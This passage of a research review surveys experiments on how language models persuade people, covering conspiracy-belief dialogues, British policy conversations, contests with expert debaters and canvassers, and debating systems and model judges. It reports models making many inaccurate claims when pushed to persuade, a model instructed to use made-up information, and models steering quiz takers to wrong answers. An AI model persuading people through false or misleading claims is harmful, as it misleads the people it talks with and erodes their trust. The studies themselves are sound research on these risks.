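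The researchers also picked out the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. They contained 22.1 claims on average, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate, across all conditions. That is six or seven false or doubtful claims per conversation instead of about one.

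The errors seem to be a by-product of pushing a model to produce more facts than it can get right, rather than the reason its arguments persuaded people. Across all the conditions, controlling for the total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive. The researchers also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information, and it was no more persuasive than when they had asked for facts. This is weaker evidence, because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

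Accuracy can also improve without much loss of persuasiveness. When the researchers trained open models to imitate successful conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 points and persuasiveness hardly changed.

### Conversations with believers in conspiracy theories

An earlier experiment shows that a model can persuade people while making almost no errors. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds, replying to that evidence. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model. The conversations reduced belief by about 20%, for example from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2%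 of the model's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

*Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper in 2026. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis used different screening rules from those described in the manuscript, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data on 2,044 believers, in which the reduction is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had independently reproduced the result in two experiments.

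Later experiments changed one feature of the conversations at a time. *Just the facts* tried eight versions with 1,297 people, and the effect survived most of the changes. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested whether it matters that the persuader is a machine. It does not seem to, since Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that beliefs changed whether people thought they were talking to a machine or a person. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues extended the result to some especially old and entrenched beliefs in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*.

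Writers have been debunking stories about faked moon landings for decades, so a model can answer a believer with arguments from its training data. Rand agreed, telling New Atlas in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that there is plenty of debunking information on the classic theories and that the model is good at pulling it together. He and his colleagues therefore turned to the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, which were too recent for anyone to have written much about them.

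Across two experiments, 1,514 American adults who believed conspiracy theories about these events had a conversation with a chatbot, read a sheet of 15 referenced facts, or chatted about cats and dogs. The conversation lowered people's confidence in their theories by about seven points compared with the chat about pets. The drop seems smaller than for the old theories, though the models and participants were different. The chatbot used facts when there was more hard evidence, and when there was little, it warned people against jumping to conclusions and asked them to examine their reasons.

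The chatbot was five to seven times as effective as the fact sheet. This counts against the simplest version of the information explanation, in which any relevant facts are enough to change someone's mind. People probably skim fact sheets, and a general sheet can miss the one detail that a believer's theory depends on.

### Is it good news that facts persuade?

In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford (2025) writes that models seem to change people's minds the way other people do, by citing evidence and making arguments. He thinks there would be reason to fear them if they could do it with psychological tricks. He also expects that if models start to spread lies, people will stop trusting them and will no longer be persuaded.

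The conspiracy experiments fit this view well, because the model was right and people moved towards the truth. The British experiments fit it less well, because participants moved towards whichever position the researchers had assigned, and the conversations that moved them furthest contained the most errors. They were responding to what looked like evidence, and few people can check 22 claims in nine minutes. Nothing later alerts them that a claim about hospital waiting times was false, so trust might take a long time to erode.

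Accuracy may depend on whether the facts favour the assigned side. A model can argue that the moon landings happened using only true claims, but one told to defend a weak policy soon runs out of them. This could help explain why language models made almost no errors in one experiment but got more than a third of their claims wrong in another, although the experiments also used different models, prompts and methods of checking. Lin and colleagues found that in all three countries, models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for candidates on the political right, so accuracy can vary with the side even when the task is the same.

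### Known facts or new arguments

There is good evidence that these models persuade by supplying many known facts. Asking for facts was the most effective instruction, and persuasion rose with the number of claims. Most of the claims were probably already in print, since a fact-checking model with web search could hardly have rated 81% of them accurate otherwise. The evidence that the models don't persuade by inventing new arguments is more indirect. Larger models should be better at devising arguments, but in the single-message study, models beyond a modest size were little more persuasive.

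The second half doesn't follow, because nobody scored the arguments for novelty. A new argument can consist entirely of known facts. Suppose a model combined published figures on missed hospital appointments, bus routes and household incomes into a case for free buses that nobody had made before. Counting claims would not distinguish this argument from an equally long list of familiar points. None of the eight prompts asked for an original argument, so the experiments also provide little evidence of what a model would do if it had to find one.

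Messages also vary enough in persuasiveness that novelty could explain some of the difference. In the single-message study, the persuasive effects of individual messages had a standard deviation of 3.42 points after adjusting for the issue and the model. The standard deviation between models, after adjusting for their size, was 0.98 points. What a message said thus mattered more than which model wrote it. The more persuasive messages may have been more original, or they may have led with the strongest familiar point.

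Machine-written arguments are more likely to change opinions because their claims are new to the reader than because nobody has made them before. A fact that someone has already taken into account gives them no new reason to change their mind, and a person who reads 25 claims is more likely to find one they didn't know than a person who reads five. The researchers could have tested this explanation by asking participants which claims they had already heard, but they don't report doing so.

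A study could test whether known facts or new arguments change opinions by varying the number of facts and the novelty of the argument independently. Researchers would collect several hundred model-written arguments on a range of issues, and experts who did not know how persuasive the arguments were would search earlier writing for each one. The researchers would then create four groups of texts of equal length, pairing new or familiar arguments with many or few facts. They would check the facts to keep accuracy the same across groups, assign readers at random, and ask beforehand which considerations the readers already knew. If known facts explain the persuasion, texts with many facts should change more opinions than texts with few, whether or not the argument is new. If novelty also contributes, new arguments should change more opinions than familiar ones with the same number of facts,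 even among readers who had never heard the familiar argument.

Such a study would need many arguments as well as many readers. If the effects of arguments within a group have a standard deviation of 3.42 points, comparing ten new arguments with ten familiar ones gives a standard error of √(3.42²/10 + 3.42²/10), or about 1.5 points, however many people read them. With an error that large, the study could miss a real difference of two points. With 50 arguments on each side, the standard error falls to about 0.7. The harder part may be finding 50 arguments that experts agree are new.

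## Language models against human persuaders

Comparing language models with skilled human persuaders can help show whether models produce arguments that people had missed. A model that wins because its arguments are better may have found some, but there is less reason to think so if it wins by delivering more arguments in the same time.

Earlier comparisons disagree about whether language models or humans are more persuasive, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* attributes much of the disagreement to differences in study conditions. The skill and effort of the human persuaders probably matter a good deal. A model that is more persuasive than unmotivated participants from a survey website may still be less persuasive than a champion debater.

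### Online participants and paid persuaders

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, arranged 600 online debates with 900 participants. Each participant debated either GPT-4 or another participant for ten minutes, defending a randomly assigned side of a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Half of the opponents, human and GPT-4 alike, received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

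GPT-4 did best when it had the personal facts. The odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people without such facts (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%). This means GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent in 64.4% (1.812/2.812) of the comparisons that were not ties. Without the facts, the odds were only 21.9% higher (interval −16.2% to 77.3%), so GPT-4 may have had no advantage.

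The paper originally reported that the personal facts made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The corrected difference between GPT-4 with and without the facts is 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6%. The experiment therefore no longer conflicts with the larger studies in which personal data added very little, though it is too small to rule out a big effect.

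The human opponents were a weak baseline because, on average, they did not persuade participants. In every condition except the one with GPT-4 and personal facts, participants tended to move towards the side they themselves were defending.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 888 people to take a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted about each question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with one of 354 human persuaders, who earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

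Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human, a gap of 7.6 percentage points (4.7 to 10.6). Some of them would have chosen that answer anyway, so it is more informative to compare them with people who took the quiz alone, who got 70.2% of the questions right. Honest persuasion raised accuracy to 82.4% with Claude and 78.0% with a human, and misleading persuasion lowered it to 55.1% with Claude and 62.4% with a human.

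Claude's advantage began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question, which leaves about four points by the tenth. Quiz takers seem to have learned to distrust it. Once Claude had argued for an answer that a quiz taker was confident was wrong, that person went along with Claude 60.5% of the time afterward, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 had no significant overall lead over the human persuaders from the first experiment.

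Paying people does not make them good at persuasion, however. The human persuaders wrote an average of 14 words per chat, against Claude's 70.

In an earlier, simpler test, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared single messages from GPT-4 and human experts on polarised American political issues. Their paper, *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, reports a preregistered experiment with 4,955 people. GPT-4's messages rivalled the experts' in persuasiveness and did better on some issues. But experts writing a single message can't listen and respond, which is where one might expect human skill to matter.

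### From random laypeople to champion debaters

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (later retitled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited much stronger human persuaders and let them hold whole conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four preregistered experiments, in which persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants.

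The first three experiments measured opinions. Participants rated their support for one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a model or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral subject. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The persuading models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, were instructed to argue with facts and evidence, the strategy that had worked best in the *Levers* experiments.

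The human persuaders came from four groups. The first was 132 ordinary users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They earned £12 an hour, and the top 10% received a £10 bonus.

The researchers found the second group through a three-week persuasion tournament, in which 1,154 Prolific users competed over four rounds and 9,475 conversations. Eighty-seven of the top performers went on to face the models. They competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to the models.

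The third group was 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. Four had been world champions and 11 had been continental champions. The debaters voted on which proposals all the persuaders would argue, picking those they expected to argue most persuasively. They had three weeks' notice, did about eight hours of paid research each, and could win the same prizes as the tournament group.

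The fourth group was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and received the proposals a week in advance.

The models changed opinions more than every group did:

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, against the control group | Models' lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points (6.7 to 9.7) |
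| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points (3.1 to 6.1) |

Choosing the top tenth of ordinary people through a tournament raised the persuasive effect by 2.5 points. Competitive debaters, who had years of experience and did eight hours of research, had an effect only about one point larger than the tournament winners did. The intervals for the two estimates overlap, so this difference is uncertain.

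A group's average could hide a few individuals who beat the models. The debaters held about 18 conversations each, too few to measure anyone precisely, so the researchers used a statistical method that pulls extreme individual results towards the group's average. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 points, four points below the models' average of 13.9 in the first two experiments. Because this method could hide an exceptional persuader, the researchers also computed the estimates without it. Three of the 318 persuaders' estimates were then significantly higher than the models' average at the 5% level. If every persuader had equalled the models, about 16 would have scored significantly higher by chance (0.05 × 318).

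The models led on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Their lead was wider among participants who initially opposed the proposal and so had more room to move. It was also wider among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 points) than among the better informed (5.4 points). That fits the idea that claims persuade when they are new to the reader, though the 1.6-point gap could have other causes.

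### Coaching the debaters

The researchers then tried to help the debaters catch up. In the second experiment, 43 of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could read the instructions the models had received and practise against the models. They could also reread their earlier conversations, see how much each one had changed the participant's view, and look up what a model would have written in their place at any point. Then they argued the same issues again with new partners.

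The debaters wrote 19% more words per message after coaching and made about 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation, a rise of 54%. Their effect on opinions rose by 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so coaching may not have made them more persuasive. The models' lead narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7). The starting figure is 6.0 rather than 4.6 because this analysis estimates the models' effect separately for each experiment.

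The debaters barely improved with the coaching tool, which is indirect evidence that the models' advantage did not come from a handful of unfamiliar arguments about these ten proposals. Human board game players have improved after studying programs that beat them. Similarly, the debaters could have read any such arguments in the tool and used them, since they are experts at taking up a good argument and had hours to look for one. However, they may have found better arguments and lacked the time to type them.

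### Slowing the models down

The two sides differed most in how quickly they replied. In the first experiment, the debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to send one. The models averaged 294 words and replied in under a second.

The second experiment therefore included models that had to keep to human length and speed, with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per reply. The software could simply delay each reply, but controlling the length was harder, because the models followed word limits only loosely. Every day the researchers gave each model a new target length, ℓ_t, that corrected for its earlier errors:

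ℓ_t = (E − p_t M_t) / (1 − p_t)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M_t is the model's average so far, and p_t is the share of planned conversations already completed. If E is 51 words and the model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations, its new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6, or 45 words, which would bring its final average back to 51. The slowed models ended up averaging 55 words, close to the coached debaters' 59.

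With these limits, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The same models without the limits were 4.2 points more persuasive than the limited ones (2.8 to 5.5). Participants were randomly assigned to one version or the other, so this is good evidence that length and speed together caused the 4.2-point difference.

The study doesn't show which of the two mattered, because the limit changed both at once. Participants also rated the slowed models as more human, by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale, so some participants had probably guessed that a partner who wrote 300 words in a second was a machine. In the debates that Salvi and colleagues ran, people who believed they were facing a machine moved further towards its side, although losing the argument may have led them to believe that.

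### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think speed matters because it lets a model fit more facts into a conversation. The models made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Software counted the claims and checked each one with a web search.

Participants' ratings of their partners support this explanation. Slowing the models lowered scores by about 12 points each for the strength of the partner's arguments and for how much participants felt they had learned. Scores for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by roughly half as much.

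The researchers also compared the average number of claims with the average effect on opinions across 13 human and model conditions from the first two experiments. On a logarithmic scale, the number of claims accounts for 89% of the variation in effect between conditions (R² = 0.89). The relationship is about as strong among the human groups alone and among the models alone. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between humans and models. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words.

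This R² describes 13 averages rather than thousands of separate conversations, so its high value is less impressive than it seems. The researchers also did not assign the number of claims at random, a weakness the study shares with the *Levers* experiments.

The debaters also seem to have been more persuasive per claim than the models. An increase from 12 claims to 37, about 1.6 doublings, came with a gain of 4.2 points, or 2.6 points per doubling. At that rate, the coached debaters, who made between four and five claims, should have finished about 3.6 points behind the slowed models. Instead the two groups tied, and the interval excludes a gap that large. This rough calculation from averages suggests that a practised human can make up for having fewer facts by choosing or presenting them better.

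The total number of claims predicted persuasion better (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). If participants had noticed and discounted false claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. But participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' feeling that the partner had lied or made things up, even though some models were more accurate than the human groups and others were far less accurate.

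Liu and colleagues instead found that Claude's more frequent use of words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", statistically accounted for part of its lead in their quiz. This explanation did not hold in the expert study, where the models used fewer such words than the humans did and adjusting for them did not reduce the models' lead.

More claims might persuade more people for at least three reasons, which the researchers say their data cannot separate. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person is open to. Or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims.

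Which explanation is right affects how useful new arguments are. If people need to meet the right argument, an original one might persuade someone whom the familiar ones had left unmoved. If a long list is enough to impress them, originality doesn't help, and twenty familiar claims will persuade more than one excellent new one. Researchers could test this by adding true but trivial facts to a strong case. The added facts should help if people respond to quantity, and do little if they need the right argument.

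In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values, or questions and listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the models led them by 6.0 points. This is evidence against the idea that the humans lost because they relied on facts, where a machine has the advantage.

### Donations to charity

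The fourth experiment measured donations, because participants can change their answer on a rating scale without giving anything up. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers worked for AppcoUK, which had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude's instructions were to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

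Compared with a control group that chatted about something else, people who talked with Claude gave 21.3 pence more (16.6 to 26.0), and people who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more (1.5 to 11.6). The difference was 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1). Claude therefore raised roughly three times as much extra money, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect is so uncertain. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with Claude, and those who gave also gave more.

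Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, from stirring emotion to helping people plan their donation. Ratings this uniform are little help in identifying which technique worked. The researchers note that people who have just been convinced may rate their partner highly on everything.

Giving away part of a small bonus is also easier than signing up for a monthly payment. And the canvassers had to type, though their experience presumably comes mostly from talking to people, so they couldn't use their voice and presence as they would on a doorstep.

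### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the same proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. The models had moved these participants by 12.9 points immediately after the conversation, but the effect had fallen to 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) by the follow-up. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), so it may have disappeared. The models' lead over the human persuaders was still statistically significant, at 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4).

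The 1.9 points that lasted are unlikely to be a demand effect, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out. Nobody knows how much of the 11 points that disappeared was persuasion that wore off and how much was never a change of mind.

The follow-up also tested the worry that the models' fast, long messages may leave readers little time to think of objections. If so, the models' effects should have faded faster than the humans', because psychologists have found that opinions formed without much thought tend to fade sooner. Instead, the models kept about a seventh of their effect and the humans about a twentieth, although with numbers this small the true shares could easily be the same.

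The researchers detected no lasting difference in donations. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, they offered its participants a new £1 bonus. Those who had talked with Claude gave an average of 1.4 pence more than those who had talked with a canvasser, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0. The researchers had not preregistered any part of this follow-up.

### Which comparison is fair

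Whether a model should have to write at human speed depends on what the comparison is for. The full-speed result better predicts the effect of a chatbot on a campaign's website, because the campaign has no reason to slow it down and visitors will get all 294 words at once.

Even so, the set-up probably exaggerates that result. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep machine-written text out of the human messages, and they prevented human persuaders from typing while waiting for a reply. By the second experiment, the debaters had done about 16 hours of paid preparation, but they still had to compose every message on the spot. A campaign worker with prepared answers might lose by less.

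The slowed version is more useful for judging who makes the better arguments, because both sides then have about the same number of words. In that version, the models tied with the debaters. Studies of single messages, where writing speed gives no advantage, had similar results. In Anthropic's 2024 study, Claude 3 Opus did not differ significantly from the human writers in persuasiveness, and GPT-4 rivalled the experts in a 2025 study.

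The debates run by Salvi and colleagues fit this pattern less well. GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and it wrote less than its human opponents. It still did at least as well as they did, and better when it had the personal facts, probably because those opponents weren't very good. Speed probably doesn't explain all of the models' lead over laypeople in the expert study either. The slowed models moved opinions by nearly ten points, about as far as the coached debaters did, while random laypeople moved them by 4.7.

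The speed limit may also have put the models at an unfair disadvantage. The facts-and-evidence prompt had worked in conversations where they could write at full speed. With 50 words per message, a prompt to make only the single strongest point might have worked better, and the slowed models might then have won.

### Where the results may not carry over

All the conversations took place in text. Rapport and reputation may matter more in a courtroom or a negotiation, although the researchers cite experiments in which video persuaded people only slightly more than text did. They also note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than debaters and canvassers.

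The ten proposals were British, and the debaters had chosen them to suit their own strengths, which should have helped the human side. The gap might differ on a wider set of issues. On moral questions about which people rarely change their minds, for example, both sides might have no effect.

Participants had signed up for paid studies, and many took part in several conversations. The models' lead appeared in participants' first sessions, so practice with the format doesn't explain it. A bigger difference from ordinary life is that the researchers assigned the topic and the partner. Participants could leave after two turns, but they were being paid and most stayed for about 15 minutes. Few people would otherwise spend that long arguing about policy with an unknown chatbot, and Kalla raised the same doubt about survey experiments in general.

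The persuaders were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade. Friends and doctors send persuasive messages too, and people may trust them in a way that a stranger can't match by making more claims.

Nobody scored the conversations for novelty, and outsiders can't for now because the researchers have published only 24 example transcripts. They withheld the rest because the conversations often contain personal data and could be used to train more persuasive models.

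## Debates scored by judges

In a formal debate, two sides argue for and against a stated claim, called the motion, and a judge decides who argued better. The judge doesn't have to agree with the winner. A judge who dislikes free buses can still rule that the side defending them won, because only that side answered every objection. A debate score can therefore reflect qualities that a measure of opinion change misses, such as whether the speeches keep to the motion, rebut the opponent's points, follow a clear order and use evidence well.

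The score also depends on the opponent. The same speech may beat a weak debater and lose to a strong one, who will attack its weakest premise. The 56 elite debaters in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* talked to members of the public instead of a strong opponent, and nobody judged who had argued better.

### Logic, rhetoric and dialectic

Researchers usually divide the quality of an argument into three parts. The most common version, according to *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), comes from Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017). *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the parts as follows. Logical quality, or cogency, is much the same as Johnson and Blair's standard of acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises. Rhetorical quality, or effectiveness, is how well the argument can persuade its audience, which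 depends on credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, tone and arrangement. Dialectical quality, or reasonableness, is how much the argument helps to resolve the disagreement, including how it deals with the other side's case.

Suppose Amy says free buses would cut traffic, because bus trips rose by 40% in a town that dropped its fares. Ben replies that most of the new passengers used to walk, and that car traffic there barely changed. Amy answers, "Think of a nurse who pays £4 a day to get to the hospital. Free buses would save her £900 a year."

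On a scale from 1 to 3, Amy's answer might get 2 for logic, because the saving is a reason for free buses but doesn't show that they are worth the cost. It might get 3 for rhetoric, because it is clear and easy to picture. It gets 1 for dialectic, because she doesn't answer Ben's point about traffic. If she had said, "You're right about traffic, but the better reason is what fares cost people who can't afford a car", she might have scored 3 for dialectic and 2 for rhetoric. The nurse example could well change more readers' opinions, but a debate judge would notice that Amy had dropped her first argument.

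Even experts often disagree about such scores. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) describes a collection of 320 posts from online debate sites, which three of the researchers behind the 2017 scheme scored from 1 to 3 on 15 dimensions: the three main ones, their eleven subdivisions and overall quality. The researchers' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so even on overall quality they disagreed about half as much as they would have by scoring at random. A single judge's verdict on a close debate is therefore weak evidence.

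The 15 dimensions do not include originality. In *R-Debater* (2025), 20 members of a university debate association rated machine-written speeches on six dimensions, which also leave it out. A familiar argument can therefore get full marks on either list.

### IBM's Project Debater

Project Debater, which IBM began in 2012, was the best-known debating machine before modern chatbots. On 11 February 2019 it debated Harish Natarajan, a finalist at the 2016 world universities championships, on whether to subsidise preschool. Each side had 15 minutes to prepare, then gave two speeches of up to four minutes each and a closing statement of up to two minutes.

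*An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system built as a chain of separate programs rather than one language model. The first program searched an index of about 400 million newspaper articles for sentences that made a claim about the motion or gave evidence for one. Neural networks ranked the sentences by relevance, and another component worked out which side each one supported.

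A second program drew on a library of general arguments that people had written or edited by hand. For example, an argument about black markets could be used in a debate about banning almost anything. To prepare rebuttals, the system listed claims the opponent might make, checked a transcript of the opponent's speech to see which had come up, and looked for an answer to each. A final program removed repetition, grouped the remaining arguments by theme, and put them into a template with one paragraph per theme.

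Across 78 test motions, 42% of the output came from the newspaper search, 27% from the library and 18% from stock phrases. The rest was rebuttal. People had therefore already written most of the arguments, and the system could be original in how it selected and combined them, but hardly in the individual points.

The audience in 2019 voted before and after the debate. Support for subsidies fell from 79% to 62% and opposition rose from 13% to 30%, so Natarajan won, although more people said the machine had enriched their knowledge (58%) than said he had (20%). Slonim and colleagues point out that the contest was lopsided, because Project Debater could win over at most the 21% who didn't already support subsidies, while Natarajan could win over the 87% who didn't already oppose them. This kind of vote also measures opinion change without a control group.

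In a broader test, crowdworkers read opening speeches on the 78 motions without knowing who or what had written them. Fifteen people rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech. Project Debater scored above every automatic alternative, including a version of the early language model GPT-2 trained for the task, but significantly below expert human debaters. In *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, Slonim told Scientific American that the system was "somewhat inferior on average" to the experts.

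Another test included a second speech, in which the system had to answer an opponent. Twenty raters per motion judged whether it performed decently, and its average rating was at least 4 out of 5 on 50 of the 78 motions. But the opposing speech was a recording of a human debater replying to a different human, so the opponent never attacked what the system had said. The raters also didn't score human experts' second speeches for comparison.

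Many of the system's mistakes came from using material that matched the topic of a motion but not the dispute. On a motion to increase the use of artificial insemination, it used arguments about livestock. On a motion to stop subsidising athletes, it discussed injuries and illness and only partly addressed whether subsidies were a good policy. It also ran short of material. In a second set of motions, its speeches averaged 793 words on the motions where it scored worst, compared with 1,496 where it scored best.

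Slonim and colleagues concluded that debate was an area "where humans still prevail". They also presumed that a single system trained end to end could not readily debate, but that presumption held only briefly.

### A language model against experienced debaters

*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B, a general-purpose language model, in 100 Oxford-style debates. Its opponents were 20 experienced human debaters. Each debate had six turns, with one side arguing for a motion and the other against it. Five independent raters read each debate without knowing who the debaters were, picked a winner and scored the debaters from 0 to 100 on 11 dimensions of quality.

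The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth out of 21 on average performance score. The 51.2% is presumably 256 of the 500 individual verdicts, since it can't be a share of 100 debates. If those verdicts were independent, the 95% interval would be about 47% to 56%. But raters of the same debate tend to agree, and if all five always did, there would in effect be only 100 verdicts and the interval would widen to about 41% to 61%. The model could therefore have been somewhat better or worse than the average opponent.

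The sixth-place ranking is also imprecise. If the debates were spread evenly, each person took part in five, so a couple of bad motions could move someone several places. The ranking uses performance scores rather than wins, so a debater can win only half the time and still rank sixth, for example by getting high marks for clarity in debates they lose.

The model generally scored above the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality. It matched them on most dimensions of substance, including convincingness, evidence and originality. Belluzzo and colleagues don't name a dimension on which it scored lower. Project Debater had come close to experts on opening speeches by reusing material people had written for newspapers and for its library. Llama was competitive with humans over a whole debate, against opponents who answered it, without a purpose-built chain of programs.

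The originality score matters here because few studies have people rate both the originality and the convincingness of the same arguments. Raters found the model's arguments about as original as those of experienced debaters. But raters can only report what is new to them, so other people may have made the arguments before. The averages also don't show whether the most original arguments were the convincing ones.

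The raters' own views tended to shift towards the side they picked as the winner, whether that was the model or a human. Judging a debate and being persuaded by it are therefore related in practice, even though a judge can pick a winner without being persuaded. Raters may have picked the side that persuaded them, or they may have picked a winner first and then adjusted their stated views to match.

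The result probably understates what the best models of 2026 could do, though it is hard to guess by how much. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and by the time the paper appeared in May 2026, the model was well behind others such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Llama was already ahead on presentation, so a newer model would have to gain mostly on evidence, rebuttal and originality. Nobody seems to have published a similar contest between a 2026 model and experienced debaters.

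### Policy debate and an automatic judge

*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepDebater, which is built for American policy debate. In this format, popular in schools and colleges, one team proposes a plan and the other tries to show that it is a bad idea. Teams build their cases from "cards", which are long quotations from published sources, each with a citation and a one-line summary of what it is meant to prove.

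The system searches more than three million cards that human debaters have used in tournaments. It divides the work among copies of GPT-4.1 mini. One writes search queries, another drafts an argument from the retrieved cards, and a third criticises the draft until it approves it or reaches the limit on review rounds. Separate groups of copies handle the harm the plan would fix, the reasons it would work and the possible objections. For each later speech, the model receives the whole transcript so far.

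Human experts judged only parts of DeepDebater's output. Five debate coaches, each with more than ten years of experience, rated three "advantages" (arguments that the plan would have some benefit) from DeepDebater and three by humans, without knowing which were which. On a scale from 1 to 5, DeepDebater averaged 4.32 for quality against 3.65 for the humans, 4.45 against 3.98 for factual accuracy, and 4.81 against 4.05 for how faithfully the summaries matched the quotations. The researchers ran this comparison three times. The results are decent evidence that the system can build a good part of a case, but six arguments per comparison is a small sample, and the coaches saw no rebuttals.

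In 20 simulated rounds, DeepDebater faced a human-written opening case, and a language model, Google's Gemini, chose the winner from the transcript. DeepDebater won nine of the ten rounds in which it opposed the plan and eight of the ten in which it proposed one, or 85% overall. With so few rounds, the 95% interval is about 64% to 95%. More importantly, the human contribution was a prepared speech, so no person answered DeepDebater's replies, and the rounds don't show that it could beat a human team. The paper's title includes the word "superpersuasive", but nobody measured whether the system changed anyone's opinion.

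Roush and colleagues also had Claude and GPT-4.1 judge the same 20 transcripts. DeepDebater won 80% of the debates under Claude and 83% under GPT-4.1, although one verdict on each of 20 debates can't produce 83%. The similar figures suggest that the result doesn't depend on a quirk of Gemini, but they are weaker evidence that the verdicts are right. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), on a competition for debating systems, reports that leading models often agree strongly as judges, partly because they belong to the same family and learned from the same text. Estimates of accuracy based on their agreement did not reliably match the competition's official scores.

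### What sways a model judge

The first large tests of model judges showed that irrelevant features affect the judges' verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defined three biases. Position bias is a preference for a text because of where it appears in the prompt, and most of the judges tested favoured whichever came first. Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers even when they are no better. Self-enhancement bias is a model's preference for its own writing.

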